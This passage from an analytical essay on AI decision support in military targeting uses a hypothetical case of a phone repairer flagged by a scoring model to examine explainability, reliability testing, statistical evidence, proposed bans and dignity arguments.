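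Existing rules on decision support do not fill the gap. The American and British principles and the Political Declaration apply to a program like Idris's, but each government is left to enforce them on itself. Article 57 applies to the strike whatever software the army used, but it does not require anyone to keep the model's score or the reasons for it. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, but its resolutions do not bind states.

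## Can an explanation justify targeting a person?

Suppose the army gives Idris's family the phone records, the model, the audit record and a faithful account of where his 74 points came from. The family would know how the army came to kill him, but they could still ask whether those reasons were good enough to kill anyone. Some people who study military AI would require explanations, others would accept proof that the model is reliable, and others would forbid machines to select people at all.

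### Reasons a commander can judge

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes a widely held view that AI should do what people expect of it, "and it must do so for intelligible reasons". A model can meet one of these demands without the other. If Idris's model gave a high score to every phone repairer in the country, an officer could predict its output perfectly but would have good grounds to ignore it.

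Commanders need reasons partly because they have other evidence to weigh. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a later report that the Red Cross commissioned from Holland Michel, notes that the law calls for decisions based on information from all available sources. An officer can't combine a score with another source without knowing what information went into the score.

If the precision of Idris's list, 29 per cent, is the chance that he is a fighter, the odds are 400 to 995. An informer then reports that Idris is in touch with fighters. If such reports are five times as common about fighters as about other people, and this one were new information, the odds would rise to 2,000 to 995, a 67 per cent chance. But 26 of Idris's 74 points already come from those contacts, so the report adds little. An officer who sees only the total would count the contacts twice.

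Investigators need reasons too. According to an article in the defence publication War on the Rocks, the investigators who reviewed the 2021 Kabul strike reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. If nobody can follow how a system nominated a target, the army loses this way of learning from its mistakes. Similarly, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people make errors, but others can identify, understand, learn from and forgive them.

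Responsibility also depends on the reason for a mistake. If a false label raised Idris's score, the fault lies mainly with whoever supplied or accepted the label. If the score came from accurate records of a repair shop, more of the blame belongs to the analyst who asked no questions. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who have ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations they neither produced nor reviewed. Boothby thinks commanders may generally assume a system is lawful if their state issued it and they stay within its stated limits. That seems fair to commanders, but it means the people who approved the system have more to explain.

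It is hard to decide how much explanation to require. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, acknowledged that nobody had made clear what level of understanding the law requires or how to measure it. The essay *Controlling Command* proposes authorising systems that give clear, explainable reasoning. But a model trained on data that mislabelled rescue workers could also give clear reasons. A useful rule would have to require good reasons, and a person would have to judge whether they were good.

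### Reliability in place of reasons

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design a system or diagnose its faults. Soldiers, he argues, need to know when the system will and won't work, which they can learn in training without knowing why. A Swedish defence research report quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre also found the explanation methods of its time useful mainly to developers.

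Holland Michel points out that nobody who sends an autonomous drone into a network of tunnels can know exactly what it will do there. Wood replies that nobody can know this about a soldier either. He says a better test is whether people can predict how the drone will respond to a given situation.

He also thinks explanations can do harm. A short one may leave out the factor that misled the model, while a complete one may take too long to read in combat. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image model produced nearly identical heat maps for two labels of the same picture, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". If officials treat explainability as a formality, they may also give a system to people who know little about it.

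Wood compares opaque AI with a combat dog. Nobody can look inside the dog's mind, but its handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written guide would help a stranger much. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows food is nearby would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?"

The philosopher Alex John London made a parallel argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it works. They can't always explain their own diagnoses, and some treatments with convincing explanations have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful tests of accuracy can matter more than explanations.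 *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) extends the point about unexplained diagnoses to soldiers' decisions, which under stress have always depended on fear, memory and partial information.

All this is convincing for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it fits a target list less well. *Stop Saying “AI”*, a later paper by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), favours judging particular systems over judging "AI" as a whole. Nine days passed between the approval of Idris's file and the strike. An analyst with that much time is closer to Wood's engineer looking for a fault than to a missile crew, and Wood agrees that explanations help find faults.

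The comparison with dogs also depends on feedback. Wood sees within seconds whether Buddy has found food, but an analyst may never learn whether a dead man was a fighter. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if they miss more real targets. But Lavender officers described lowering the threshold on days without enough targets, which would increase false positives.

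### Proving reliability on people

A test of precision requires people whose status the army has established without the model, for instance by capturing them. Suppose an army checks *n* flagged people at random and all of them turn out to be fighters. To be 95 per cent confident that precision is above some value *p*, it needs

$$p^n\leq 0.05$$

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model's precision is at least 90 per cent requires checking 29 of the people it selected and finding no mistakes. For 99 per cent precision, it requires checking 299. The NSA had only seven known couriers, and with that many confirmed cases, even a perfect result would be compatible with a precision of 65 per cent.

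The result may also go out of date. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that the behaviour of trained software can't be reliably predicted outside the conditions of its training. At a threshold of 90, the model in Idris's town flagged 250 of the 500 fighters and about 100 other people. The table shows how two later changes could affect this result (the numbers are invented).

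| Situation | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the army tested the model | 250 | 100 | 71% |
| After four in five fighters have left town | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| If they stay but stop swapping handsets | 25 | 100 | 20% |

The 100 innocent people have the same scores in every row, because they don't know which habits make them look suspicious and have no reason to change them. Their attributions stay the same too, so an explanation of any one score wouldn't reveal the problem. But if the army knew that the model relies heavily on handset swaps, it would know which change in the enemy's behaviour to watch for.

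London's comparison with medicine is weakest here. Fighters who learn how an army finds them will change what they do. Diseases don't usually respond to a published trial, though bacteria that become resistant to a drug come close. Doctors can also follow up their patients, and patients take a drug for their own benefit.

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, accepts reliability as a reasonable test for software that classifies objects but considers it less suitable for software that predicts enemy behaviour. Scoring Idris is closer to prediction, even though the score looks like a classification, because whether he is a fighter depends on what he does and will go on doing.

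Testing would also require staff. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were unfinished in April, according to a government audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Other parts of the Pentagon also test systems, so these figures don't show that testing is impossible, but they are a bad sign for a policy that would depend on it.

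Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to trust a system that may be reaching right answers for the wrong reasons. For target lists they probably aren't, because an army that doesn't know the reasons can't tell when the answers will stop being right. He expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds where mistakes would do more harm. Explanations would then be part of the evidence that a system is reliable, but they wouldn't settle what to do about a particular person.

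### Forbidding machines to select people

Better tests and explanations would not satisfy those who object to machines selecting people at all. In May 2021, the Red Cross recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They would also ban those designed or used to apply force against persons, however predictable. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on their targets, duration, area and situations of use, provided people could supervise them and switch them off.

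Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty with much the same structure. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or do not allow meaningful human control, and regulate the others.

Both bans, like the UN draft, would apply to a drone that hunted for anyone with a score above 70, but not to the program that put Idris on a list. Stop Killer Robots said in 2024 that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, though the campaign found the reports about the system deeply concerning. In *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Wilkins quotes a Human Rights Watch official who describes the coalition's work as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but the coalition's proposed treaty is narrower than its work.

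Someone who objects to the selection itself would need a wider rule. An army could ban programs that rank a population but let analysts use software to search the records of a person they already suspected for another reason. Idris would then never have come to the army's attention, but neither would some real fighters, who might go on to kill people. A commander without a list might also attack whole buildings or districts instead. The case for a wider rule therefore depends partly on what the army would do without the program.

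### Dignity

Among the arguments for a ban that don't depend on error rates, the main one is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a human being should make the decision to take a life and bear the weight of it. A program that sorts people by their data can't understand what a death is or decide to show mercy. On this view, even a perfect attribution doesn't make the targeting more acceptable, because it only shows how the program treated a person as a set of numbers.

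In *AI, war and inhumanity*, Wilson (2025) calls for "rehumanization" and examines the role of emotions in military decisions. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) describe a "moral buffer" between people and responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

One reply is that human targeting can be worse. People kill out of anger, fear or prejudice, as well as by mistake. If an army killed 20 civilians for every 100 people it attacked when humans chose the targets, and a program would reduce this to ten, then refusing the program would mean ten more civilian deaths for every 100 people attacked. *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (Harper, 2024) sets out this debate, including the counter-argument that AI-enabled decisions can be as bad as human ones or worse. The argument for the program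 is strong if the numbers are real, but no army has published figures that would allow the comparison. A fair comparison would also give human analysts the same records as the program and enough time to read them.

Another reply is that dignity does not depend on the tool. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without seeing or thinking about anyone there. Wood adds that missile defences already engage crewed aircraft without human oversight, yet critics of autonomous weapons rarely complain about them. He concludes that the essential objection can't be that a machine makes a life-and-death decision.

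Wood's example shows that many people accept some delegation. But a missile defence system reacts to an aircraft's speed and heading, which are evidence of what it is doing at that moment, while the model scored Idris for resembling other men. The artillery crew may also show too little respect for the people it hits. If so, the example is more an argument against careless shelling than a defence of scoring people.

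In a more modest version of the dignity argument, the test is whether the army has a reason it could honestly give the man himself. It could tell someone, "You drove the men who planted the bomb." He could deny this or produce a witness, and he could have chosen not to drive them. If the army told Idris, "Your phone records resemble those of fighters," he could agree and still have done nothing wrong.

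An army usually can't tell a target its reasons before a strike, because a fighter would escape. But it could assign an officer to answer those reasons by arguing that Idris is a civilian, with access to the full file and the power to delay the strike. War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" to challenge targeting recommendations. Such software might have suggested a repair shop, but someone would still have had to find out whether there was one. After a strike, the army owes its reasons to the target's family as well, even when the attack was correct.

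### Ninety fighters among a hundred people

Suppose that 90 out of 100 people with the same features are fighters. That 90% precision is far higher than that of Idris's list, and it matches what +972's sources said about Lavender. May the army attack any one of the 100, knowing nothing more about him?

One argument in favour is that armies act on the word of witnesses who are right nine times out of ten. If an army attacked 100 people whom such witnesses had identified, about ten would be civilians, the same proportion as on the list. Anyone who counts only the mistakes should therefore treat the two kinds of evidence alike.

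Courts generally don't convict a person on statistics alone. In a case the legal scholar Charles Nesson invented in 1979, 25 prisoners are in a yard and 24 of them join in killing a guard. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict any one of them based only on that number.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in 2012. A witness's testimony is sensitive to the truth, meaning that if the accused had been innocent, the witness would probably have said something different, but the figure of 24 out of 25 would be the same for the innocent prisoner. They also point to incentives, since a prisoner who expects to be convicted either way gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

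Idris's shop accounts for all of his records, so they would have been the same whether or not he was a fighter. If an army attacks everyone whose records look like a fighter's, refusing to fight does not protect him.

Unlike a trial, however, an attack is meant to stop a threat and not to punish anyone, and people may die if it is delayed. If a man appears to be setting up a rocket, 90 per cent may well be enough, but then the army is relying on what it has seen him doing and not on the list. For a man who poses no immediate danger, 90 per cent seems too weak under the rule of doubt if a further check is feasible.

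The hardest case is one where no further check is possible and waiting would be dangerous. Some people would accept the attack then. They should also accept that the army would be aiming at the ten civilians themselves, rather than killing them as bystanders, whose deaths an army weighs against the value of a target.

### What evidence about one person adds

Suppose the army has 1,000 such people, 900 of them fighters, and watches each one for a week. In that time it sees 80 per cent of the fighters, but only 2 per cent of the civilians, handling weapons or meeting an attack team. (The civilians are mistakes by the observers.)

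| After a week | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen doing so | 720 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Not seen | 180 | 98 | 65% |

Observation has distinguished between people whom the model could not tell apart. It has also greatly weakened the case against 278 of them, so an army that attacked those 278 anyway would be ignoring its own evidence.

A feature attribution can't justify targeting a person. It is calculated from the person's features, the model and the reference group, which are all the same for the 100 civilians and the 900 fighters, so they all get the same explanation. A better method wouldn't change this, because faithful explanations of identical inputs have to be identical.

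The attribution can still lead an analyst to ask a useful question, such as what Idris does for a living. Suppose 8 of the original 100 people repair phones and only one of those eight is a fighter, while 89 of the other 92 are fighters, or 97 per cent. Once the analyst learns that Idris repairs phones, his chance of being a fighter falls from 90 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Both figures are accurate for groups Idris belongs to, and the 90 per cent looked convincing only because the army hadn't asked what he did.

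Some features record what a person did. If a man's phone was beside a mortar all five times it fired, that is fairly strong evidence about him, though he may be an unwilling neighbour or may have lent the phone to someone. An attribution that ranked this feature first would direct a reviewer to good evidence, but that evidence would be the location records, not the points assigned to the feature.

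### Signs a person cannot help

Many features describe a person's circumstances more than their choices. Just Security warns that biased training data can lead a system to misclassify civilians by their gender, age, race or religion. Even when kinship and address are good predictors, they may not reflect a choice, because a man can't change who his brother is and a family may have nowhere else to live.

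It is not enough to ask whether the feature describes conduct, though:

| Sign | Could the person avoid it? | Is it taking part in hostilities? |
|---|---|---|
| A brother in the armed group | No | No |
| A home in a district the group controls | Often not | No |
| Frequent calls to fighters | Sometimes | Not in itself |
| Forty-one handsets in a month | Yes, by giving up his trade | No |
| Carrying shells to a mortar crew | Usually | Yes |

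Idris chose to repair phones, but his work isn't an attack on anybody. Choice matters only when the conduct is the kind that makes a person a lawful target. The other signs may give an army reason to look more closely, and kinship can also help clear someone by explaining his calls.

Deleting the kinship feature from a model doesn't remove the influence of kinship, because a fighter's brother will probably phone him and visit his house. Attributions and counterfactual tests can help detect that influence. Suppose two of the four known numbers in Idris's records had belonged to his brothers, and each had added 6.5 points to his score. Without those calls he would score 61, below the threshold of 70. A reviewer who ran that test would know that he was on the list because of his family, and could take him off it.

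### Chapa's testimony and the look of sound evidence

Joseph Chapa has dealt with these questions as a philosopher and in the American military. Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* describes him as a senior pilot and the Department of the Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer. On 16 September 2026, he was a witness at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a House of Representatives hearing.

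His testimony covered systems that work by statistical inference, their failure in a given environment, and whether they can be audited afterwards. Witnesses at the hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The environment matters because a model's precision can be much lower in some places than it is on average. A precision of 90 per cent could consist of 94 per cent in a city and 54 per cent in the surrounding villages, if one flagged person in ten lived in a village. An officer in a village who relied on the 90 per cent shown on the screen would greatly overestimate the chance that a person flagged there had been correctly identified.

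Auditing a statistical system is also harder than auditing one decision. If an investigator finds that a dead man was a civilian, the army can reply that it expected one mistake in ten. If errors are independent and the true error rate is 10 per cent, at least three mistakes in ten strikes would happen about 7 per cent of the time, and at least nine in thirty only about 0.2 per cent of the time. So auditors have to collect records of many strikes from the same model, threshold and place, and establish who died in each. An army can't check its claim of 90 per cent accuracy if it investigates only the deaths reported in the news.

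Numbers can discourage people from checking at all. Taniel Yusef told a UK House of Lords committee that people "defer to maths a lot" (Computer Weekly, *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*). She said the calculation may be right and still be wrong on the ground. An attribution could make such errors harder to notice, as seeing a model's workings did in the apartment-price experiments.

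Idris's screen lists his handsets, known numbers and night journeys. These look like three separate reasons to suspect him, but a single repair shop produced them all. Suppose each sign appears in one civilian in 20. If the signs were independent, one civilian in 8,000 would have all three, or about 12 people in the town, and an innocent explanation would seem far-fetched. But if one civilian in 500 repairs phones, and half of the repairers have all three signs, repairers alone account for about 100 people. The attribution divides the score correctly among the three features but does not show that they have a common source.
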